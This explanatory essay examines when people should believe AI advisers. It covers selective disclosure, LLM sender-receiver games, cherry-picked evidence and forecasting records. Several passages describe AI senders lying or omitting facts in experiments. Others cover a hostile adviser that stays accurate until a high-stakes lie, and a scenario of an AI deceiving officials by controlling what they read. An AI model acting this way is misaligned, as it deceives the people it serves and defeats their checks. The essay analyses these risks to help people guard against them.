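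With no evidence she acquits everyone, and with a perfect investigation she convicts 30%. The prosecutor can do better with an imperfect one. Suppose the investigation gives a positive result for every guilty defendant and for a share q of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 70q innocent people get a positive result, so the probability that one of them is guilty is

30 / (30 + 70q).

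This is at least 50% as long as 70q is no more than 30, which means that q can be as high as 3/7. The prosecutor chooses exactly that:

| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent (70) | 30 | 40 |
| Judge's decision | Convicts all 60 | Acquits all 40 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, just enough to turn odds of 3 to 7 into even odds. No other investigation would get more convictions, because her belief in guilt must average 30% across all cases and so can reach 50% in at most 60% of them.

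The judge has no false beliefs here, but the evidence doesn't help her decide more cases correctly. She gets 70 right, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would also have gotten 70 right by ignoring the evidence and acquitting everyone.

The prosecutor has to commit to the investigation in advance. If he could look at each case before deciding whether to announce a positive result, he would announce one for all 70 innocent defendants too. The judge would expect this, learn nothing from his announcements and acquit everyone. Hiding a negative result wouldn't help him as long as she knew which investigation he had run, because she would treat silence as a negative result. He would benefit, though, if he could run ten investigations in secret and show her only one.

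Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that some real senders are committed in this way. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. An AI that runs its analyses in private has made no such commitment. But commitment never hurts the sender, so 60% is also the limit for a prosecutor without it, provided the judge is rational and understands what the prosecutor is doing.

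### When the sender doesn't need to commit

Titova and Zhang show that checkable statements can often take the place of the commitment that the prosecutor's method relies on. In their model, the sender already knows the truth and can make any true statement about it, however vague. An AI sales agent may therefore be able to use the method even though buyers usually can't see how it decides what to show them.

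Suppose the cars' values are spread evenly between £0 and £10,000, and every car costs £6,000. Buyers who knew each car's value would buy 40% of them. For every car worth at least £2,000, the agent proves that fact and reveals nothing else. These cars are worth £6,000 on average, so buyers are just willing to take them, and the agent sells 80% of its stock. The agent doesn't need to commit to this policy, because it can't offer the proof for cars worth less than £2,000 and it already sells all the others.

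According to Titova and Zhang, the sender does as well without commitment as with it if one of its best plans meets two conditions. Each possible truth must lead the receiver to one definite action, and the sender must never do worse than it would by revealing everything. Such a plan always exists when the receiver has two options and the truth can vary continuously.

The prosecutor's plan fails the first condition because it convicts three-sevenths of a group of innocent people who are all alike. Without commitment, he would use the incriminating message against every one of them. If the cases differed in many small, checkable ways, he could win convictions in close to 60% of them just by choosing which details to prove. An AI with a long file on every car or customer has many such details to choose from.

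### What happens when both sides are language models?

Outside such models, a listener often has time to check only a few of a sender's claims. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies this with a game called MixTalk. Language models play both the sender and the receiver, so the game doesn't measure how people would respond.

The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and the receiver tries to work them all out. Tools can check half of the facts, but the receiver may use them only two to four times in the 12-fact version, depending on the game, and three to eight times in the 24-fact version. The sender gains if the receiver overrates certain facts. Each claim the sender makes reduces its payoff, and so does a lie exposed by a reliable check.

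Five models played both sender and receiver: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skills in the two roles are "largely inverse". Kimi was the second-best sender and the second-worst receiver, while Gemini was the best receiver and the second-worst sender. But GPT-4.1-mini came last in both roles, and five models are too few to establish a rule.

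The penalties did not stop the models from lying. Kimi did well in the small version by inventing and exaggerating, but the receivers caught it more often in the large version. They caught Grok, the best sender overall, far less often.

The researchers then changed the rules for one pair, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. Without any checking, Grok invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver could see the truth about anything Grok disclosed, Grok mostly stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones instead. The receiver was most accurate under this rule and least accurate without checks, so the rule helped the receiver even though Grok switched from lying to omission.

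Mahmud and colleagues also tested a defence called Tournament Oracle Policy Distillation. They identified the best-performing receiver in each game and calculated how often these winners checked each kind of claim and how much they spent. They then gave Grok these figures as advice when it was the receiver, with a spending cap 25% above the winners' average. In the large version, Grok's average score rose by 6.5%, and its shortfall relative to the best receivers, when it faced its most difficult opponent, shrank by 23.6%. In the small version, the improvements were 0.8% and 5.1%.

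Most of the gain came from spending less on checks, and Grok was not noticeably better at working out the truth. The researchers also reused the senders' old messages, whereas a sender that knew about the advice could put its lies where the receiver seldom looks.

True statements alone can mislead language models too. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models selected true reports about news events. In one case, the reports placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later mentioned his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, which no report had established. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of such unsupported claims.

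Models can also get better at choosing what to reveal. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models try to change another model's position on debate topics. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 were more persuasive, and rewarding a small model for successful persuasion during training made it roughly as good as much larger ones. The receiver was again a language model, although 45 people who reviewed its decisions judged them broadly reasonable.

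### How hard is it to find the right facts?

A sender with a long list of true facts still has to find a combination that persuades the listener. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats this as the computing problem of deciding whether any selection from the list would bring a rational listener to a target level of belief. Checking a proposed selection is quick, but finding one may take very long, since 20 facts allow about a million selections and 40 allow about a trillion.

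Wojtowicz proves that the problem is NP-complete, like the search for a short mathematical proof. Computers can check a solution to such a problem quickly, but most computer scientists believe that no method can always find one quickly. This helps explain why a case built from public information can persuade people. For example, a lawyer may take months to put together an argument that a juror can follow in an hour.

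The published proof has a flaw. It sets the target at complete certainty and uses only facts that never count against the claim, so the sender can reveal everything without searching for the right facts. The theorem does hold for lower targets, where facts can both support and weaken the claim. If each fact answers some of a listener's objections but also slightly weakens the claim, the sender needs the smallest set of facts that answers all the serious objections. This is the set cover problem, which has long been known to be NP-complete.

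The theorem is about the worst case, and Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is sometimes easy. For example, a sender can make an average look high by reporting only the highest measurements.

In the hard cases, each extra fact doubles the number of possible selections, so a sender who tries them all can handle only about ten more facts with 1,000 times more computing power. But senders rarely need the best selection, and AI has made it very easy to find a good one.

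Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) showed in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that checkable statistical analysis can still mislead. They gave AI agents the same data and question but opposing beliefs, for example about whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told them all to be rigorous. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one, which took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. On all four questions studied, agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results.

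On immigration, the gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even in data shuffled to remove any real relationship. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 reports, and human expert panels passed 31 of 40 by majority.

Nobody had told these agents to mislead. A sender who wanted a particular answer could buy 100 such runs for $168 and publish the most convincing one. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found a weaker effect on the numbers. When two kinds of agent were told to look for results that supported a hypothesis, their estimates barely moved, but one kind still wrote conclusions that favoured the hypothesis.

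### Asking how the sender chose the evidence

Suppose an AI shows a patient a test in which a drug worked. If such a test comes out positive 80% of the time for a drug that works and 5% of the time for one that doesn't, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16. But if the AI ran 20 independent tests and shows her only the best, she would see a positive result 64% of the time even if the drug were useless, and the ratio falls to about 1.6. She therefore has reason to ask how many tests the AI ran, though its answer is an unbacked claim unless she can check it.

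Researchers register their plans in advance so that others can check whether they chose the analysis after seeing the results. This works for a clinical trial because nobody has the patients' results yet, but it works badly for an analysis that relies on a language model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains that anyone can run the model repeatedly in private and register the version that worked. The paper proposes committing to the analysis before the next model comes out.

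A receiver who has the data can check whether a reported result is unusually extreme without asking the sender. Miao and colleagues suggest having AI agents run many plausible analyses to estimate the probability of a claim at least as extreme as the reported one, which they call the m-value. By this measure, 13.5% of the analyses that human researchers reported in the immigration study fell in the most extreme 5%, which suggests that some researchers had favoured striking results.

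*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a similar use of agents, in which they would run every defensible analysis and show how much the conclusion depends on which one is chosen. Easy search can therefore help the receiver as well as the sender. But the comparison will mislead if the agents share a bias, and a bank or car dealer may refuse to hand over its data.

### Giving an opponent the same evidence

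A defence lawyer with access to the prosecutor's evidence could examine the 60 defendants who got a positive result. If the lawyer could prove which 30 were innocent, the judge would convict only the other 30. The judge wouldn't need to know what to ask for, because the lawyer has an incentive to look for what the prosecutor left out. The judge could also check the missing facts much faster than she could have found them. But the lawyer would need to be about as good at searching as the prosecutor, which could be a problem if only one of them has a powerful AI.

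The opponent also needs to see all the reports, not just the selected ones. Hu and colleagues had five copies of a model read the same selected reports and vote. In another test, a judge model reviewed the reports along with the five readers' conclusions. Both methods still accepted more than half of the unsupported claims. The readers' agreement added little because they had all worked from the same selection. Checking whether any single report directly supported the claim helped more, raising accuracy by 5.6 to 29 percentage points.

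An opponent will select evidence too. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents produced conflicting reports, and reports on both sides passed review. Someone who read one from each side might not know which to believe, but she would at least discover that the data could support either conclusion, which she couldn't have learned from one report.

People who talk to a company's chatbot seldom have an opponent on hand to challenge it. A bank's customer could show the adviser's five charts to a rival bank's AI, or to one she pays for herself, and that AI might notice that something was missing. But it couldn't show her the sixth chart unless the bank released it. Without a legal requirement, the bank has little reason to do so.

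## Does a record of correct predictions justify believing the next claim?

A customer who can't check what her bank's AI adviser tells her can still ask how often it has been right before. If it has predicted interest rates correctly for two years, she has some reason to listen to its next forecast. That reason is weaker the more easily an adviser with no skill could have built the same record.

On a question with two equally likely answers, a guesser is right half the time. If a skilled forecaster is right 90% of the time, one correct answer is 1.8 times as likely to come from the forecaster as from the guesser, and ten in a row are about 357 times as likely. A sceptic who started at 100 to 1 against the forecaster having any skill would end at more than 3 to 1 in favour. Easy questions provide much weaker evidence. If anyone who picks the obvious answer is right 90% of the time and a skilled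 forecaster 95%, ten correct answers in a row are only 1.7 times as likely from the skilled forecaster.

A prediction is good evidence of skill if it is:

- precise ("inflation will be above 3% in March" can turn out false, while "prices will remain a concern" hardly can)
- dated, so that the forecaster can't wait indefinitely for it to come true
- public, or at least sealed, before the event
- hard to guess
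- part of a complete record that includes the failures

Developers often test AI forecasters on past events so they don't have to wait for outcomes. They try to hide everything published since, but the answer can still appear in search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that, in such a test, narrowly beat superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results. They also tested it on 64 questions that were still open, but said these were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

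### Scoring probabilities

Good forecasters give probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, and the usual way to grade them is the Brier score. This is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an AI gives each of ten events an 80% chance, and eight of them happen. Its squared error is 0.2² = 0.04 on each of those eight and 0.8² = 0.64 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.16. An AI that gave all ten events a 100% chance would have an error of 0 on eight and 1 on two, for an average of 0.20. Both predicted the same outcomes, but the second was overconfident. A forecaster minimizes its expected squared error by stating the probability it believes.

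Scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare because some questions are easier than others. Someone who gives the sun a 99% chance of rising each morning will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001.

### How to seal a forecast

An AI may want to prove later that it made a forecast without giving it away now, for instance because traders would copy it. It can publish what cryptographers call a commitment:

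1. The AI writes "The Bank of England will cut rates in February: 80%" and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the whole text through a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters.
3. It publishes the string somewhere that records the date.
4. After February, it publishes the text and the random number. Anyone can run the same function and see whether the strings match.

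Changing 80% to 90% in the forecast would produce a different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Without the random number, an outsider could hash every likely forecast until one matched.

The seal proves when the AI made this forecast, but not how many others it made. An AI could seal "will cut" and "won't cut" separately and open only the one that came true. To prevent this, the AI has to announce in advance how many forecasts it is sealing, and then open all of them.

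### Ten correct forecasts without any skill

A fraudster can give somebody a perfect run of forecasts without knowing anything. Suppose an AI tells 512 people that a share price will rise this week and another 512 that it will fall. Whatever happens, 512 people have seen a correct forecast. The next week it writes only to those 512 and splits them the same way, which leaves 256. After ten rounds and 2,046 messages, one person has received ten forecasts, all correct.

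Suppose a sender tells half of 1,024 people that a share price will rise this week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only those who received the correct forecast. After ten weeks, one person has seen ten correct forecasts in a row. Her run is no evidence that the sender can predict anything, even though a guesser would manage it only once in 1,024 tries, because the scheme was certain to leave one such person whichever way the price moved. Before trusting the sender, she should ask how many people get ten correct forecasts from schemes like this and how many get them from real experts. Schemes are the more likely source, since sending messages takes little effort and hardly anyone can predict weekly share prices that well. She could expose the fraud by finding one of the other 1,023 people, or avoid it by counting only forecasts that the sender publishes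 to everyone.

Starting with a million recipients would leave about 977 with a perfect run. An AI could also talk to each recipient privately and answer their questions, so they would have little reason to compare predictions with one another.

Even without fraud, a record can look more impressive than it is if only successes are reported. One developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a betting site for future events, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. At fair odds, the chance of doing this by luck is at most 1 in 55,000. However, millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Newspapers don't report on the users who bet $35 and lost it. The winnings are still some evidence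 of skill, since few users would attempt such a run, but they are weaker evidence than they seem.

### AI forecasters and skilled humans in 2026

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about level with the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months.

| Comparison (2026) | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions, August | Superforecasters, using forecasts from 2024 | AI ahead, 76.6 to 75.6 |
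| Metaculus, spring | Team of ten professionals | Humans ahead by 1.25 points per question |
| Metaculus, summer | Team of ten professionals | Humans ahead by 0.26 points per question |
| Metaculus Cup, summer | Anyone who entered | AIs came first, second and fifth |

ForecastBench is an ongoing forecasting test by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, software generates its "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices and conflict records, while its "market" questions come from prediction markets and often concern one-off events. The ForecastBench index runs from 0 to 100, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50.

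The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AIs had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and a system from the startup Cassi AI now ranked above them on market questions for the first time.

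The human forecasts are the weak point in this comparison. Superforecasters made them once, in July 2024, and the latest models answered none of the same questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. It also points out that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices included in its instructions.

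*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that an AI would have scored 70.9 on market questions by simply repeating the price it saw. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent knowledge came from the market.

Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters clearly beat the price in a simple test, and with so many entries, chance alone could produce about two winners. Dominus gives these two more credit because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is fair for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark was designed to include. But the Institute had singled out Cassi because of its high score, so luck could still explain Cassi's result.

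Metaculus, a forecasting website, makes a fairer comparison because professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals' lead over the ten best bots was far too small to rule out chance. A year earlier, the lead was about 20 points per question. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

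The spring results also varied by type of question. Metaculus found the bots ahead by 3.47 points on questions with a numerical answer, but behind by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. There were only nine multiple-choice questions, so the last figure means little.

The Metaculus Cup attracts keen amateurs as well as experts, so winning it is less impressive than beating the professionals. But the win shows that someone can build a good record with little time and money. Jeffrey Liang, who made the winning bot, says it took less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars.

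### Where the record runs out

These scores come from questions that resolve soon and have clear answers, but officials often want to know things like what a policy would achieve over ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in tests about a year earlier, AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a particular party wins an election. Even a good answer wouldn't show whether the party would cause the crash, because a weak economy might lead to both the party's win and the crash.

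Researchers can't rerun history to check causal forecasts, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This tests whether an AI can separate causes from coincidences, though real governments are harder to predict than a game.

Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI went on to solve one. A single miss at 5% is weak evidence, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that a good general forecasting record doesn't extend to AI progress.

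People are buying these forecasts anyway. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Hedge funds are quick to buy, and the startup Mantic has worked for the British government. A company can replace the model behind a product and keep the name, so buyers need to check which version made the predictions in the record.

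### An accurate adviser can still be hostile

A forecasting score measures an adviser's skill, but the customer also needs to know whose interests the adviser serves. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser gains credibility by giving accurate information, so an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend while the stakes are low and then use that credibility to deceive when they are high.

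Suppose the bank's adviser answers 100 small questions and then one about where the customer should put her savings. She checks every small answer and would leave after a single lie. A hostile adviser could gain £10 by lying about a small matter or £10,000 by lying about her savings. Lying about a small matter would lose it the chance of the larger gain, so it answers the small questions as accurately as a friendly adviser of equal skill. Each correct answer is therefore equally likely from either adviser, which means it has a likelihood ratio of 1. If she was 90% sure at the start that the adviser was friendly, she should still be 90% sure after 100 correct answers.

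That may not be enough for the big decision. If she would gain £2,000 by following a friendly adviser and lose £30,000 by following a hostile one, the expected value of taking the advice is

0.9 × £2,000 − 0.1 × £30,000 = −£1,200.

She would have to be about 94% sure before it was worth following an adviser that had never been wrong.

The 100 answers do show that the adviser is competent. *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2017) likewise separates ability from bias, in a model where both are uncertain. When experts tell the truth, the decision maker learns about their ability but not their bias, which she learns about only if they sometimes misreport. Truthful answers help her with the current decision but can leave her worse at choosing whom to trust with the next one.

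Her record of the adviser is more useful if hostile advisers sometimes lie about small matters. One that lies about 2% of them has only a 13% chance of getting through 100 without a lie. A clean record would then raise her confidence from 90% to about 98.5%, which is enough to act on. She can make such lies more likely by disguising which questions matter, or by asking some that look important but whose answers she already knows. Neither method works against an AI that can recognise a test.

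Sobel's enemy also has to wait until a lie is worth losing its reputation. A human adviser who cheats one client may alert the rest, but an AI system could lie to a million customers in the same afternoon and lose its reputation only afterwards. The bank could also make a friendly adviser hostile by changing its instructions, which would leave the adviser's past record unchanged.

### Would officials believe a powerful AI because it had been right?

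A debate on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, applied this worry to governments in early 2026. One side argued that powerful AIs would be extremely persuasive, mainly because they would be useful and usually correct. The argument concerns AIs that outperform people at every job done remotely and speed up AI research a hundredfold. It assumes that they are trying to deceive and that nobody has taken precautions. It runs roughly as follows:

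1. Officials use AI for briefings, summaries and advice, and those who refuse fall behind those who don't.
2. Ignoring the AI proves costly. In the story that illustrates the argument, a politician dismisses its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ends up spending $40 million on emergency repairs.
3. The AI then tells her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. A think-tank report, emails from constituents and a remark by her chief of staff all seem to fit, but each traces back to the same AI.
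4. Anyone who tries to correct her has to compete with an AI that summarises and filters what she reads. Rival AIs may be unable to expose the lie, or may have reasons not to.

On this view, the AI needs people to accept an odd but believable claim now and then, not an obvious falsehood such as 1 + 1 = 3.

A critic replied that such AIs would be much like today's human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political leanings. Politicians trust these advisers too much or too little, the critic said, and democracies survive it. The critic accepted that things would be worse if events became so hard to follow that officials had to defer on everything, but called that a problem of deference rather than persuasion. The other side answered that a human adviser reaches few decision makers and leaves most of the thinking to them, whereas one AI could advise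 many and control what they all see. The critic then agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to AIs that capable.

The politician's decision about her adviser tests the first argument. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 2% chance that he is disloyal. A friendly AI would accuse him 90% of the time if he were disloyal and 1% of the time if he were not, so its accusation has a likelihood ratio of 90 and raises her estimate to 65%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI is hostile, wants him gone, and would accuse him whether or not he was disloyal. The ratio falls to about 8, and her estimate rises to only 15%. Even if a friendly AI never made a mistake, the ratio could not exceed 10. The other reports add nothing if they all come from the same AI.

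So the AI's past accuracy shouldn't be enough to get the adviser fired, but people may not reason this way. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, a model that had been right in four conversations persuaded 95% of students in the fifth. Officials may even act on an AI's claims before it has a good record. One participant in the debate mentioned British police who banned an Israeli football team's fans from a match, citing evidence that included an AI's invented account of an earlier visit by the team.

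The comparison with technical advisers fits the AIs of 2026 fairly well. They are about as good as top human forecasters at short-range questions, so an official who gets conflicting answers has no strong reason to side with the AI. The comparison fits less well if AIs become much better forecasters than humans. A human who disagreed with the AI would then usually be wrong, and an official who kept overruling it would suffer for it. In that case, the two sides of the debate are describing the same danger, whether they call it deference or persuasion. The politician believes the accusation because of the AI's record, and a hostile AI can exploit that.

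Even an excellent record of correct predictions might contain no cases like the one the user faces. Few accusations of disloyalty are settled clearly enough to score, so years of accurate budget forecasts are weak evidence that an AI's accusation is true. The user can ask for the original emails and have them checked by someone who doesn't get their information from the same AI. She also needs to be able to stop using the AI if the emails turn out to be fake.

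## What can an AI's payments buy?

An AI can offer people money even if they have no reason to believe what it says. Suppose the bank gives its AI adviser a budget for winning over a sceptical customer. The adviser could pay her to move her savings into the fund, to listen to a presentation about it, to post a good review of it, or to believe that it is a good investment.

| What the bank pays for | Example | What it can check |
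|---|---|---|
| An act | £100 for moving her savings | Whether the money moved |
| Attention | £5 for a 20-minute presentation | Whether she can answer questions about it |
| A stated opinion | £10 for a five-star review | Whether the review appeared |
| A sincere belief | £50 for believing in the fund | Nothing directly |

Like the shopkeeper who is paid £60 to stock a product, a customer who is paid £100 to move her savings into the fund can do it without changing her mind about the fund. If the bank instead offers £50 to everyone who believes in the fund, anyone who wants the money will say she does, and the bank can't tell who means it. It could look for things only a believer would do, such as recommending the fund to her mother, but if it pays for recommendations, it is buying another act that people can do without believing in the fund.

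The best evidence on such payments comes from experiments in which human researchers paid the money. People might react differently to an AI.

### Paying for an act

*Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 8,286 Swedish adults under 50. The researchers offered one group 200 kronor (about $24) for getting a first dose within 30 days of becoming eligible. Sweden's public health agency matched the participants to national vaccination records, so the results didn't rely on self-reports.

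In the control group, 71.6% got vaccinated. The payment raised this by 4.2 percentage points, or about one in seven of the people who would otherwise have gone unvaccinated. The difference persisted after 50 days, so the payment did more than speed up vaccinations that would have happened anyway.

Another group wrote down the arguments most likely to convince someone else to get vaccinated. This raised the share who said they intended to get vaccinated by 2.7 percentage points, but actual vaccinations rose by only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. The payment raised intentions by 3.7 points, so judging by intentions alone, the writing exercise would have looked almost as effective. But the exercise was brief and nobody argued with the participants, so a long conversation with a persuasive AI might do better.

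The payments were more expensive than they look, because the researchers had to pay everyone in the group who got vaccinated, and about 94% of those people would have done it for nothing. Each extra vaccination therefore cost roughly $430. An AI that could identify the reluctant people would spend less, at least until others learned to pretend to be reluctant.

### Paying for attention

People can avoid a chatbot that tries to change their minds, which is one reason Velez and co-authors doubted that AI persuasion would have much effect outside experiments. A payment might get people to listen to the chatbot.

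In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid a random group of regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN, the conservative American channel's rival, for a month. According to CJR (2022), the group included more than 300 of the roughly 800 viewers they recruited, and they paid each one $15 an hour and quizzed them regularly on what they had seen. These viewers watched nearly six hours of CNN a week, so a month of one person's attention cost around $375.

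People who were paid to watch opposing news learned from the coverage and became more moderate in their attitudes, according to *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of Broockman and Kalla's 2025 paper. Picot, who interviewed the two researchers in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, writes that they explain the effect by how networks choose stories. Each network reports the stories that suit its own side and leaves out others. The payment exposed people to facts that their usual channel omitted.

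But Broockman told The College Fix that participants went back to Fox, and to their old political beliefs, once the payments stopped. The researchers hadn't told participants to avoid Fox while they were being paid, and Truth or Fiction reports that some recorded it to watch later. Broockman, quoted by PolitiFact, thinks partisan media is powerful partly because its audience doesn't want to watch anything else.

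An AI would need much less of a person's time. At $15 an hour, a 14-minute conversation like those in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues would cost $3.50. The conversation might be less persuasive than in those experiments if listeners knew that the AI's operator had paid for their time in order to change their minds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a campaign chatbot was less persuasive once people knew its purpose.

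### Paying people to say something they don't believe

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had male Stanford students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. They then paid some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the experiment had been fun. ($20 then was worth more than $200 today.) Afterwards, an interviewer who seemed unconnected with the experiment, and who didn't know what anyone had earned, asked the students to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

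Students who had told nobody anything gave an average rating of −0.45, compared with −0.05 for those paid $20 and +1.35 for those paid $1. The difference between the first two groups was not significant. Both payments got students to make the statement, but only the smaller one seemed to make them believe it.

Festinger and Carlsmith explained this with the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Students paid $20 had a good excuse for lying, but those paid only $1 did not, and could feel better by deciding that the tasks had been quite fun after all. If this is right, someone who wants to change people's beliefs should pay them only just enough to make the statement.

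The evidence for this is thin. Each group had only 20 students, after the researchers dropped 11 others. Three of the 11 had refused to be hired, and five suspected what the payment was for.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a much larger test of the theory, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. They used a later version of the experiment, which varies how free people feel to refuse rather than how much they earn. Some participants wrote an essay arguing against their own view. Those who felt free to refuse didn't change their minds more than those who felt less free, although the theory predicts they would, because they can't blame anyone else for their choice. However, both groups ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote about something neutral.

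This casts doubt on the explanation for the 1959 result, but it doesn't directly refute the result itself, since Vaidis and colleagues didn't vary the payment. A simpler possibility is that people who have to think up arguments for a position find some of them convincing. If so, an AI could change some minds by paying people to argue its case, and the size of the fee might not matter much.

The AI would still have trouble finding out whether its payment had changed what people thought. Festinger and Carlsmith could learn what their students thought because the students gained nothing by giving the interviewer a high rating. If the interviewer had paid for high ratings, the students would have given them to even the dullest task.

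### Small payments that make a later lie believable

A payment can also make a dishonest payer seem honest. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of romance-baiting scams, in which criminals spend weeks befriending someone online and then steer them towards a fake investment site. The site shows the victim some early profits and often lets them withdraw real money. Once the victim has invested much more, the criminals block withdrawals and invent fees or "system errors" to extract further payments.

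Suppose a fake site lets 100 people withdraw £50 each, at a cost of £5,000. If two of them then invest £10,000 each, the criminals are £15,000 ahead, so they can afford the small payments as easily as an honest site can. If nine in ten fake sites and every honest site allow small withdrawals, a successful one has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of the site being honest, which makes it weak evidence that the site would return £10,000.

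Task scams work similarly. A supposed employer pays small sums for easy online jobs, such as liking videos, then asks the worker to deposit money to unlock better-paid ones. In both scams, the clearest warning sign is being asked to pay more before withdrawing one's own money.

Much of the work in these scams is conversation, which AI can do. To test how well, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, while the human partners persuaded 18%. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

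The study is small, and part of the gap may come from the AI recommending a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle game. The human partners also had only six hours of training. More importantly, neither partner offered or asked for money in the chats, so the study shows that an AI can build trust by talking but not what early payments would add. In the real scams, the money belongs to criminal syndicates, and insiders said that senior human staff took over when it was time to get victims to invest.

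### Do people treat an AI's offers differently?

Economists study offers with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept or refuse. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down low offers because they seem unfair.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how people respond to offers from an AI. *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?* (Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza) reports that people accepted unfair offers more often when they thought an AI had made them. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) cites two studies that found the opposite. One of them, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues,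 2025), also found less trust and cooperation when a language model made the other player's decisions. *Ultimatum Bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues) found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike.

What an AI's payments can buy may depend partly on who gets the AI's earnings. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), people bargained over 100 points with either a person or an AI agent. They accepted unfair offers from both at similar rates, but were more willing to accept the AI's unfair offers when its earnings might go to another participant. People might therefore accept a less generous offer from an AI they know is working for a real shopkeeper than from one that seems to be working for nobody.

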